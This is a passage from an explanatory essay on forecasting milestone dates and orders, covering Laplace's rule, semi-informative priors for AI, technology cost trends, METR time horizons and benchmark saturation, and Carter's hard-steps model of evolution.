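| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 12 |

The three-year count was due in late 2025, but Sempere doesn't appear to have published it. It would be useful because it covers the last period before AI systems began to solve famous problems. The five-year count, due in late 2027, will mix the rates from before and after that change.

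### What counts as a trial

Making the trials infinitely short removes the need to choose between years and months, but it leaves open whether time is the right thing to count. A year in which ten people work on a problem is a weaker test than a year in which a thousand do.

Tom Davidson, a researcher whose 2021 report estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), tried several answers. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains his method. Davidson starts counting in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. Laplace's rule, applied in years from that date, would have given a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten. To avoid such high estimates, Davidson sets the chance for the first trial by looking at other ambitious technologies and at mathematical conjectures,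 and then counts the failures. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some outside knowledge but nothing about how AI works.

The more firmly the forecaster believed the starting chance, the more slowly failures lower it. Suppose the starting chance was 1 in 100. With one virtual success, 100 failed trials reduce it to 1 in 200. With ten virtual successes, which represent a much firmer belief, the same failures reduce it only to 1 in 110.

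Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 then depended on what he counted:

| One trial is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in all the researcher-years spent so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop an AI system | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson gave each definition a weight of one third and settled on 8 percent overall. The method deliberately leaves out evidence of how close AI systems have come to the goal, which he lists among its weaknesses, so the figures are not a forecast for today. They show that the choice of trial can nearly quadruple the answer when effort is growing quickly.

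It can also change a forecast of which milestone comes first. Suppose the number of mathematicians has grown by 3 percent a year since 1859, and a fixed share of them has worked on each of our two problems since it was posed. All the work on the Riemann hypothesis up to 2026 would equal about 33 years of work at its 2026 level, and the work on P versus NP about 27. The Riemann hypothesis had been open about three times as long by then, but it would have received only about 1.2 times as much work, relative to the share of mathematicians working on it. Using this ratio of work instead of the ratio of years open (3.04) lowers the chance that P versus NP comes first from 68 to 53 percent.

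So a forecaster who counts effort rather than years gets close to the 50 percent that the half-life implies, without any data on conjectures. Most of the newer problem's advantage came from counting a year in the 1870s the same as a year in the 2010s.

### Did the proofs of 2026 break the pattern?

Both the Laplace rule and the 117-year half-life assume that each problem has a constant hazard rate, even if the rate is unknown. The two AI-assisted proofs of autumn 2026 came only 73 days apart. The Laplace rule gave the Navier–Stokes problem, open for about 90 years, a 1.1 percent chance of being solved in any given year around then. If it was independent of the Riemann hypothesis, the chance that both would be solved in the same year was about 1 in 15,000.

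That figure makes the result look too unlikely, because the two problems were chosen after they had been solved. Six Millennium problems were open at the time. If each had a generous 2 percent chance of being solved in a given year, the chance of at least two being solved that year was about 0.6 percent. This is still low enough to make a constant rate hard to believe.

The evidence for a change in the rate depends heavily on whether the proofs are correct, and in November only the Riemann proof had outside certification. If the Navier–Stokes proof turned out to have a flaw, the Millennium problems alone would be weak evidence of a change, because even if each of the six had only a 2 percent chance of being solved within a year, the chance that at least one would be solved is 11 percent. The case for a change would then rest on the hundreds of lesser problems that newspapers have credited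 to AI since September, and a newspaper's count is weaker evidence than a certified proof.

If the rate of progress has changed, forecasts of dates lose much more accuracy than forecasts of order. If AI speeds up work on both problems equally, the chance that P versus NP comes first remains 68 percent. If it speeds up work on the Riemann hypothesis three times as much as work on P versus NP, the chance falls to 50 percent, because the difference almost exactly cancels the advantage P versus NP has as the newer problem. AI may be better at some kinds of mathematics than others, but a single result in each field is too little evidence to estimate the ratio between the speedups.

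P versus NP was still open when the Riemann proof appeared, and its solution had become much harder to date. If attempts are counted from 1971, the rule gives a 1.8 percent chance of a solution in the year after the proof. But if the relevant attempts began on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI set its model to work on all the open Millennium problems, there had been only 80 days of failure by 20 November, and the rule gives an 82 percent chance. Sevilla and Erdil warn against this second kind of calculation, because the virtual success determines nearly all of the result when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. Neither figure is credible, and the waiting time gives no basis for choosing a number between them.

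### When there is a record of progress

A milestone is easier to date when it is a level on a scale, such as a price, and somebody has measured progress towards it. The central forecast is then the remaining distance divided by the speed. The distance is best measured in logarithms, because technologies tend to improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. A product that costs four times its target price and gets cheaper by 10 percent a year will take about 14 years to reach it (ln 4/0.10). A product that costs only twice its target price but gets cheaper by 3 percent a year will take about 23 years (ln 2/0.03), nine years longer even though it starts closer to its target.

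It is hard to know how far to trust the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies, household appliances and other products. They collected records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They dropped the others, including crude oil and nuclear power, so their results apply to technologies already known to be improving.

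They describe each cost as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the drift and n the shock. The more familiar way to use such data is to draw a straight line through it and treat each departure from the line as temporary. In a random walk the shocks are permanent. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 20 percent dearer than expected this year, the forecast for every later year goes up by 20 percent too.

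To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from the standpoint of past years and compared them with what happened next, a method called hindcasting. Each forecast used only the six most recent years of data and reached up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error after τ years should grow in proportion to

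τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from having misjudged the drift. With five yearly changes and a forecast ten years ahead, the terms are 10 and 20, so two thirds of the squared error comes from misjudging the trend. With 33 changes, as for solar panels, the second term falls to 3.

The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as purely random shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond explain this by supposing that shocks tend to be followed by others in the same direction. They chose the strength of this link to match the errors, so the width of their forecasts is fitted to the data rather than a successful prediction. When they estimated the link from individual technologies, it was much weaker, too weak to account for the errors. They also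 found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at long range, although the difference could have been chance for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

They also found that the faster a technology improved, the more its progress fluctuated. When two technologies are compared, the faster improver will usually have the earlier central date, but forecasters should be less sure of its yearly pace.

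### When one technology undercuts another

Farmer and Lafond use the model to calculate the chance that one technology will be cheaper than another at a given date. They take solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, and an invented competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper on average. If the two costs are independent, the difference between their logarithms follows a bell curve. The chance that solar is cheaper after τ years is the share of that curve on solar's side of zero:

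P(solar cheaper) = ½ [1 + erf(M/(√2 × s))]

where erf is the error function, a standard function for areas under a bell curve, M is solar's expected lead at that date, and s is the standard deviation of the lead. At the start M is −ln 3, or −1.10, because solar costs three times as much. It rises by 0.10 a year and reaches zero after 11 years, in 2024. At that point solar has an even chance of being cheaper, however much the competitor's price fluctuates.

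If the competitor's price doesn't move at all, their figures for solar give the following forecast:

| Year | Chance that solar is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% |
| 2024 | 50% |
| 2030 | 72% |

The probability rises slowly because the uncertainty grows along with the expected lead. A straight line would put the crossing in 2024, but there is still more than a one in four chance that it will not hold in 2030. Changing the drift from 10 percent a year to 8 percent would move the central date to 2027, and changing it to 12 percent would move it to 2022.

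These are the chances that solar *is* cheaper in a given year. A milestone is usually dated by the *first* time it happens, and solar could become cheaper in 2021, lose its lead in 2022 and regain it later. The chance that solar has been cheaper at least once by 2024 must therefore be more than 50 percent, and it is roughly 60 percent if buyers follow prices continuously and the average rate of decline is known. A forecaster who uses the formula for a single date to predict when solar will first undercut its rival will predict too late a date.

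Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, so the invented competitor would cost about 27 cents. By 2024 manufacturers in China were selling modules for well below that, so the crossing came on time or early. This is only one success, and Farmer and Lafond chose solar modules partly because their price trend was so strong. The result also covers only modules. The price of solar electricity also depends on installation, interest rates, sunshine and eventually storage, and they avoided forecasting it because they lacked consistent records.

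Price forecasts can also be based on either time or effort. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used data on 51 products to test a rule first proposed for aircraft in 1936, that cost falls by a constant factor each time total production doubles. The rule forecast costs about as well as a simple trend over time did, because total production of most products grows at a steady percentage rate. The two methods give the same forecasts as long as that growth stays steady.

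The time trend and the production rule give different dates when the growth of production changes. If a government's decision halved the growth of solar production, the time trend would still put the crossing 11 years away, while the production rule would put it 22 years away. The longer figure is right only if production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that some of the influence may run the other way, with lower prices leading people to buy more. Either rule will do if both technologies carry on as before, but if someone plans to subsidise one of them, the forecaster has to decide how much of its progress is due to production.

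### Two success rates on the same AI tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a record of progress that can be used in the same way. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success, and its 80 percent time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times out of five. In a post by METR (2026), a researcher who co-wrote the original study warned that many people overstate the precision of these figures, and that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own.

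Take a task length of three hours. Reaching it at 50 percent success is one milestone, and reaching it at 80 percent is another. Nobody needs to forecast the order, because a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time also succeeds at least 50 percent of the time. The gap between them is harder to foresee, and it depends on how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. In an analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to each model's results, which can be written as

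P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h the 50 percent horizon and β the steepness of the curve. Success is at 80 percent when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 50 percent horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80 percent one. If every horizon doubles in D months and the steepness stays the same, the 80 percent horizon needs log₂ 4^(1/β) doublings to reach the length where the 50 percent horizon is now. That simplifies to

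gap = 2D/β

The steepness can be worked out from any model with both horizons on record. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it found a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is 10.7, or 3.4 doublings. How long those take depends on which trend the forecaster believes. In January, METR (2026) published several, along with a new and larger set of tasks:

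| Doubling time | Predicted gap |
|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024, new tasks) | 10 months |
| 109 days (since 2024, old tasks) | 12 months |
| 131 days (since 2023, new tasks) | 15 months |
| 196 days (since 2019, both sets combined) | 22 months |

A round figure of four months gives a gap of 14 months. The trends since 2024 are the most relevant to a gap that began in 2025, so a reasonable prediction is 10 to 14 months.

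The actual gap at about three hours seems to have been shorter, at nine months. The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR first listed OpenAI's GPT-5 on 6 August 2025. That model had a 50 percent horizon of 214 minutes on the new tasks. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its 80 percent horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes.

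But the starting date is very uncertain. On METR's old tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of only 138 minutes, and the first model on its list to pass 3 hours 6 minutes was Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added on 19 December. The gap measured from that date is less than five months. In March, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction would put GPT-5 at 171 minutes, again short of the milestone. Even without these revisions, METR's range for GPT-5 on the new tasks ran from 117 to 480 minutes. At a doubling time of 89 days, an error that large moves the date by about three months in either direction.

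Progress also comes in jumps, as new models are released. On 20 April the highest 80 percent horizon on record was 1.5 hours, and less than three weeks later it was more than twice that, so the milestones of two hours and three hours at 80 percent success have the same date. A smooth trend would have put them 7 to 10 weeks apart.

The predicted gap may be too long, because the 80 percent horizons are probably too low. AI models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the fitted curve can account for those failures only by becoming flatter, which pushes the two horizons apart. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. This reduced the ratio between them from about 11 to a little over 4, or just over two doublings,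 and the predicted gap from 10–14 months to 6–8 months. The observed gap of nine months lies between the two predictions and is too uncertain to favour either.

Some evidence supports the assumption that the steepness stays the same. METR describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar, and when it tested various curves on tasks they had not been fitted to, the one with the same steepness for every model did best. Individual models can still depart from this pattern, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it set a record for the 50 percent horizon but did no better than older models on the 80 percent horizon.

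The steepness also sometimes determines which milestone comes first when the order isn't obvious. For example, an AI model could reach two hours at 80 percent success before or after it reaches 16 hours at 50 percent. Both horizons grow together, so the speed of progress doesn't affect the order. The 16-hour milestone comes first if the 50 percent horizon is more than 8 times the 80 percent horizon, and the two-hour milestone comes first if the ratio is lower. The ratio is above 8 on the original curve for Claude Opus 4.6 and below 8 on the alternative, so the expected order depends on how a statistician treats a few failures on tasks that take a person minutes.

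METR may soon be unable to settle such questions with its current tasks. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that they cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. The 80 percent horizon of three hours is well below the limit, but it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50 percent horizon, so poor data on long tasks affects it too.

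Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when an AI model would reach the next round milestone, a time horizon of eight hours at 80 percent success. The median expert gave it an even chance of happening by 2030, and the median for a group of forecasters with strong records was 2028. But extending the trend from Claude Mythos Preview, with a doubling time of 89 days to four months, puts it in September or October 2026. Using the lower of the two ratios, a model that reached the milestone would have a 50 percent horizon of about 34 hours, and METR has no task longer than 30 hours.

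## Does a longer wait mean a harder problem?

A long gap between two milestones doesn't establish that the later one was harder, though people tend to conclude that it was. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem 64 years after Kuzmin proved that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental. Fermat's problem may be much harder than Kuzmin's, but the two dates are not enough to show this.

A milestone takes a certain amount of work, and people supply that work at a certain rate. If the rate is steady,

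waiting time = work required ÷ effort per year

Suppose 100 researchers solve problem A in ten years, and ten researchers solve problem B in twenty. B took twice as long, but A took 1,000 researcher-years and B only 200. Researchers in a large group may duplicate each other's work, so these totals could exaggerate the difference. A was still the bigger job if 100 researchers get more than twice as much done in a year as ten do.

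Effort usually changes over time, so the total work is the sum of each year's effort. If ten researchers start on a problem and their number grows by 10 percent a year, they will have done 100 researcher-years of work after about 7 years, 1,000 after 25 and 10,000 after 48. A problem that needs 10,000 researcher-years therefore takes less than seven times as long as one that needs 100, even though it needs 100 times as much work. In a growing field, differences in waiting time understate differences in difficulty.

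Two equally hard problems can also be solved decades apart by chance. If each has a 2 percent chance of being solved per year, the average gap between their solutions is about 50 years.

### Effort and demand

Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. Bernard Sadow, who worked for an American luggage company, applied for a patent on a suitcase with wheels in 1970 and received it in 1972. The wheeled suitcase came later, although it was a much easier problem. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, while Sadow only had to add four castors and a strap to a suitcase.

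For a long time few travellers wanted a wheeled suitcase. Porters carried bags at railway stations, and department stores turned Sadow away at first, partly because they thought no man would want to be seen pulling his luggage. Demand grew as more people flew and had to carry their own bags through large airports. Inventors had patented wheeled trunks and suitcases decades earlier, with little success, so the famous order holds only for the version that sold well.

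A long wait is evidence that a problem is hard only if people were trying to solve it during that time. Even a trivial problem can stay unsolved for centuries if people put almost no effort into it.

### Feynman's two prizes

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at the California Institute of Technology about making things very small, and offered two prizes of $1,000 each. One was for a working electric motor that fit inside a cube 1/64 of an inch (0.4 millimetres) on each side. The other was for shrinking a page of a book to 1/25,000 of its height and width while keeping it readable with an electron microscope. Feynman hoped both prizes would lead people to invent new manufacturing methods.

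William McLellan, an engineer, won the motor prize in November 1960. He had built the motor by hand under a microscope, using ordinary tools. The other prize went unclaimed until 1985, when Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, used an electron beam to write the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* at the required size.

Feynman set the size of the motor just within reach of a skilled craftsman, so McLellan could meet the rule without doing what Feynman wanted. The 25-year gap is therefore weak evidence that tiny machines are much easier to make than tiny writing. In 1988, engineers at Berkeley used chip-manufacturing methods to make silicon motors with rotors about a tenth of a millimetre wide. If Feynman had asked for a motor of that size, or for one made by a new process, the writing would probably have come first, by three years.

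### From fission to fusion

The United States tested the first fission bomb in July 1945, and just over six years later, in December 1951, an experimental reactor in Idaho first generated electricity from fission. The first full test of a fusion bomb took place in November 1952, so the same gap would have put the first electricity from fusion in early 1959. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the United Nations' 1955 conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, allowed more time, predicting that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was supplying a power grid.

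The six-year gap was a poor guide because controlled fission had come before the bomb. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and later reactors made the plutonium for the bomb tested in 1945. By then, scientists had already achieved a controlled chain reaction, the hardest part of a fission power station. Engineers still had to turn its heat into electricity safely and reliably.

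Controlled fusion had no such head start. A fission reaction can run at room temperature, while most fusion reactor designs have to hold a gas in place at over 100 million degrees. A fusion bomb avoids this problem by using a fission bomb to compress and heat its fuel for an instant. So going from a bomb to power was a very different problem for fusion than for fission.

### Chess and Go

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Go was the obvious next target, and that July the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might not beat humans at Go for a hundred years or more.

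His estimate was reasonable for the methods of the time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A chess player has about 35 possible moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, so a simple search eight moves ahead has to cover nearly 7 million times as many possibilities in Go as in chess. If computers doubled in speed every two years, that difference alone would take about 45 years to make up. Programmers also had no good formula for judging who was ahead in an unfinished game of Go.

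The methods changed in 2006, when programs began to evaluate Go positions by playing out many semi-random games from each one. Rémi Coulom, who developed one of the best of these programs, guessed in 2014 that beating a top professional might take another ten years. Less than two years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo added to this method neural networks that had learned to recognise promising moves and strong positions.

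The gap between the two victories was almost 19 years. DeepMind later built AlphaZero, a single program that learned each game by playing against itself. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about 4 hours of training, and it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee after about 30 hours. Go still took longer, but only by about a day. The 19 years therefore mostly reflect how badly the methods of 1997 suited Go and how long it took to find better ones.

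### When the clock starts

The wait for a solution to an old conjecture starts when somebody poses it, whether or not anyone has the tools to solve it. By contrast, developers of AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, write problems just beyond the reach of current models, so the wait starts when those models are already close to solving them.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are an example. The first two versions are sets of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The third is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI.

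| Benchmark | Released | Early best score | Later score | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 76% (December 2024) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 85% (February 2026) | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 98% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 63% (September 2026) | Under 6 months |

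QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the Tier 4 scores. The later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50 at release. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the 63 percent score for the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the games to a model. The same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day with another harness that used features designed by OpenAI.

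A longer wait doesn't necessarily mean a harder problem. How long a benchmark lasts depends on how far beyond current models its designers set it and how fast models then improve. ARC-AGI-1 lasted by far the longest of the four, but its designers made each later version because models were getting too good at the previous one. By 2026, models were improving so fast that a harder test could last a tenth as long as an earlier, easier one.

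The dates when models reached high scores are more informative than the waits. Models reached high scores on ARC-AGI-1 first, then on ARC-AGI-2, and made most of their progress on ARC-AGI-3 last, which is the order of difficulty the designers intended. A scale that covers both tasks and AI systems makes better use of such dates than a count of months since release.

### The hard-steps model

Better records of effort, methods and starting dates would make all these comparisons fairer. But in one situation, even perfect records would not show which of two steps was harder. The physicist Brandon Carter described it in 1983 while trying to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the period when Earth can support it.

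Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, calls a step hard if it would happen given unlimited time but is unlikely in the time available. His example is throwing two sixes in a row with one die. That takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy if hundreds of throws are allowed and hard if only a dozen are.

Suppose several hard steps must happen in a fixed order before a deadline, and each has a constant chance per unit of time of being completed once the previous step is done. Nearly every attempt fails. Among the few that succeed, the hard steps all take the same time on average, even if some are harder than others.

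To see why, call the rates a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ. The probability density of a particular set of durations t₁ to tₙ is

a₁e^(−a₁t₁) × a₂e^(−a₂t₂) × … × aₙe^(−aₙtₙ)

If every expected wait is much longer than the window, each exponential stays close to 1 for any durations that fit. The density is then roughly a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ, which is the same for every such set of durations. The rates determine how often the whole series succeeds, but once we look only at successes, they cancel out. The n steps and the time left at the end divide the window into n + 1 pieces, and no piece has any reason to be longer than another. Each therefore averages

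window ÷ (n + 1)

If two steps have expected waits of 10 windows and 1,000 windows, both finish before the deadline in only about 1 attempt in 21,000. In those successful attempts, the easier step takes 32.8 percent of the window on average, and the other takes 33.6 percent even though it is 100 times harder. The remaining 33.6 percent is left over. The durations also vary so much among successes that the harder step is quicker 49 percent of the time.

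The economist Robin Hanson developed the model further. In *The Great Filter* (1998), he gives the example of someone with one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each.

| Dials on the lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
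| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

About 0.24 hours are left at the end. The times are enough to tell an easy lock from a hard one, since the one-dial lock takes about 35 seconds, close to its usual 36, but not enough to tell that the five-dial lock is ten times harder than the four-dial one.

Researchers have applied the same mathematics to cancer since 1953, and it is better tested there. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains that a human cancer typically requires six or seven mutations in one cell, and that the expected wait for each is much longer than a lifetime. Almost every cell fails to complete the series, but a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 percent of people develop cancer. The model predicts that the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the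 time available, so with six steps, twice the time makes success 64 times as likely. Cancer data confirm a power law of this kind, which supports the model's account of when the whole series finishes but does not directly support its claim about the length of each step.

The model assumes a strict sequence, but a milder version of the same effect can distort any list of successes. A historian might list the problems that mathematicians posed in 1900 and solved by 2000. On that list, problems with an expected wait of 1,000 years would have taken 49 years on average, and problems with an expected wait of 100,000 years would have taken 50. The historian would need to include the problems that stayed open, as AI Impacts did with its conjectures, to see that the second kind is much harder.

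### Does Earth's history fit?

Carter's formula also gives an estimate of the number of hard steps. If humans are the result of the last one, n steps should use up n/(n + 1) of the window on average. Carter first took the window to be the Sun's main lifetime of about 10 billion years. Humans appeared about halfway through, which suggests one hard step, or perhaps two. Later climate studies found that the Sun may make Earth too hot in only about a billion years. In that case, five sixths of the window has passed, and the formula gives five steps. Carter considers anything from four to eight plausible.

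Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, also arrive at five critical steps. They count from 4.5 billion years ago to a billion years from now, which makes the average interval between steps about 0.9 billion years. One candidate set is the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, complex multicellular life and humans.

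Hanson and colleagues show how uncertain such counts are. They estimate that complex life has 1.1 billion years left, which implies about four hard steps so far. But life took roughly 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies more than twelve. They settle on a middle estimate of at least six.

The intervals in Earth's history do look fairly even. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives an average interval of 0.84 billion years between the five candidates, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The model predicts a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion for five hard steps in this window, so the intervals are more even than it would usually produce. This may be because Lingam and Loeb, who chose the candidates, looked for important transitions about 0.9 billion years apart. The spacing of their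 list is therefore not independent evidence for the model.

The model also weakens the common argument that life must start easily because it appeared early on Earth. Hanson (1998) replies in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that an early origin is compatible with a hard one, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where the later steps also had time to happen. With five hard steps and Lingam and Loeb's dates, the first step happens within 0.8 billion years in 54 percent of successful histories and within 0.4 billion years in 31 percent, so neither date would be surprising even if life almost never begins.

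Mills and colleagues explain the timing differently, and suggest there may be no hard steps at all. They argue that each step became possible only after the environment changed, whereas Carter had assumed that Earth was suitable for every step from the beginning.

Oxygen is the main example. The atmosphere held no more than traces of it for up to 52 percent of Earth's history, and oxygen may not have settled near its modern level until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of that history had passed. Complex cells and animals both need some oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's level, and an open fire needs about 88 percent. Humans therefore could not have evolved and lasted much earlier, however easy the biological steps were. If this is right, the long intervals reflect how slowly the planet changed and are very little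 evidence of how hard it is to evolve a brain.

Many biologists regard the candidate steps as improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest two other reasons why a step might seem unique. The first species to make the transition may have occupied all the available space and prevented others from following, or several lines may have made it and all but one died out without leaving a recognisable trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* independently acquired a structure similar to the chloroplast, the part of a plant cell that captures sunlight, 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had long believed that complex cells acquired the chloroplast's ancestor only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably have no evidence that it happened twice.

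A good reply to the argument from oxygen is that living things produced the oxygen, so its late arrival may itself have depended on a hard step. Carter draws on the palaeobiologist William Schopf's suggestion that the evolution of sex led to more diverse life, which buried more carbon and so left more oxygen in the air. Mills and colleagues accept that if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, a geological version of the hard-steps model would survive. Their case is also weaker for the two earliest candidates, life and photosynthesis, which came before the oxygen. There they have to rely on more disputed factors, such as the temperature of the early oceans.

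They claim only to have offered a testable alternative to Carter's model, not to have refuted it. If a transition was hard, its traces should be rare in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. A third explanation is that catastrophes repeatedly set evolution back. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo completed steps. All three explanations can account for a long delay, but they imply different levels of difficulty for the steps.

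### Abilities that evolved late

The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec judged how hard an ability would be to build into machines by how long it took to evolve. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that single cells evolved for billions of years and animals that perceive and move for hundreds of millions, while humans, farming and writing all appeared within the last few million. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can sense the world and act in it. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec likewise expected a skill to be harder to reproduce the longer animals had been evolving it.

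Their argument implies that machines will become good at reasoning before they become good at seeing. Chess fits this forecast, but the later record is mixed. By 2015, computers could match a trained person at labelling objects in one standard set of photographs. They could not hold a fluent conversation on most subjects until several years later, although language evolved hundreds of millions of years after vision.

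In evolution, as in human invention, the wait depends partly on how much effort goes into the problem. Natural selection does not aim at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and that learning is worth less to an animal likely to die young. Much of selection also acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Reasoning, like the wheeled suitcase, may have come late because there was little demand for it for most of the time.

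Counting effort can also support Brooks. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons in total, while humans before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸. If the last steps to human reasoning took place in such a small population within a few million years, evolution did not have to try many designs.

It is unclear when the wait for human reasoning began. If it began with the great apes, it was short. If the crucial change could have happened in any animal with a reasonably capable brain, the wait may have lasted hundreds of millions of years. In either case, farming and writing could have followed quickly once the change had happened. The burst of progress at the end shows that farming and writing were fairly easy given a human brain, but it doesn't show that the brain was easy to evolve.

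The hard-steps model limits how much difficulty can be hidden in this way. Humans and octopuses share a small wormlike ancestor that lived at least 560 million years ago. Suppose there were five hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, and one had just finished when this ancestor lived.

| Hard steps since the ancestor | Chance that they fit into 560 million years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 8% |
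| 3 | 1% |

One very hard step between the worm and us is therefore quite possible, but a long series of them is not. This gives Brooks and Moravec some support, because it suggests engineers will not need dozens of separate strokes of luck to get from a simple brain to a human one. But this conclusion depends on the model being correct, and it puts no limit on how hard the one step could be.

Shulman and Bostrom mainly object to a broader form of the argument, that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it before long. They compare a case where intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, anyone able to ask how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, so our existence may not tell us which case is true.

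The answer depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy. According to the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers of our kind. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence isn't evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour theories on which more observers like us exist. That makes the view that intelligence evolves easily about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more credible, enough to outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to settling a factual question this way.

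Under the self-sampling assumption, the most useful evidence comes from outside our own ancestry, because our existence guarantees that our ancestors evolved whatever human intelligence requires, but not that any other branch of life would. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed complex learning and tool use separately. Moravec used such cases as early as 1976, and Shulman and Bostrom agree that they rule out many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

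In a slide presentation, Shulman describes three remaining possibilities. Human intelligence may be easy to evolve from the ancestor we share with crows and octopuses. The hard step may be the one from crow or octopus intelligence to ours. Or the ancestor may, by extraordinary luck, have had a kind of brain that later species could easily extend. This last possibility is hard to exclude because nervous systems like ours evolved only once.

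Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence may still be extremely hard to evolve, but that the evidence should make us somewhat more confident that engineers can build it. Evolutionary dates are even weaker evidence about which ability engineers will reproduce first, since natural selection works under limits that engineers don't, such as having to produce animals that can digest food and survive infancy.

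### When a gap does indicate difficulty

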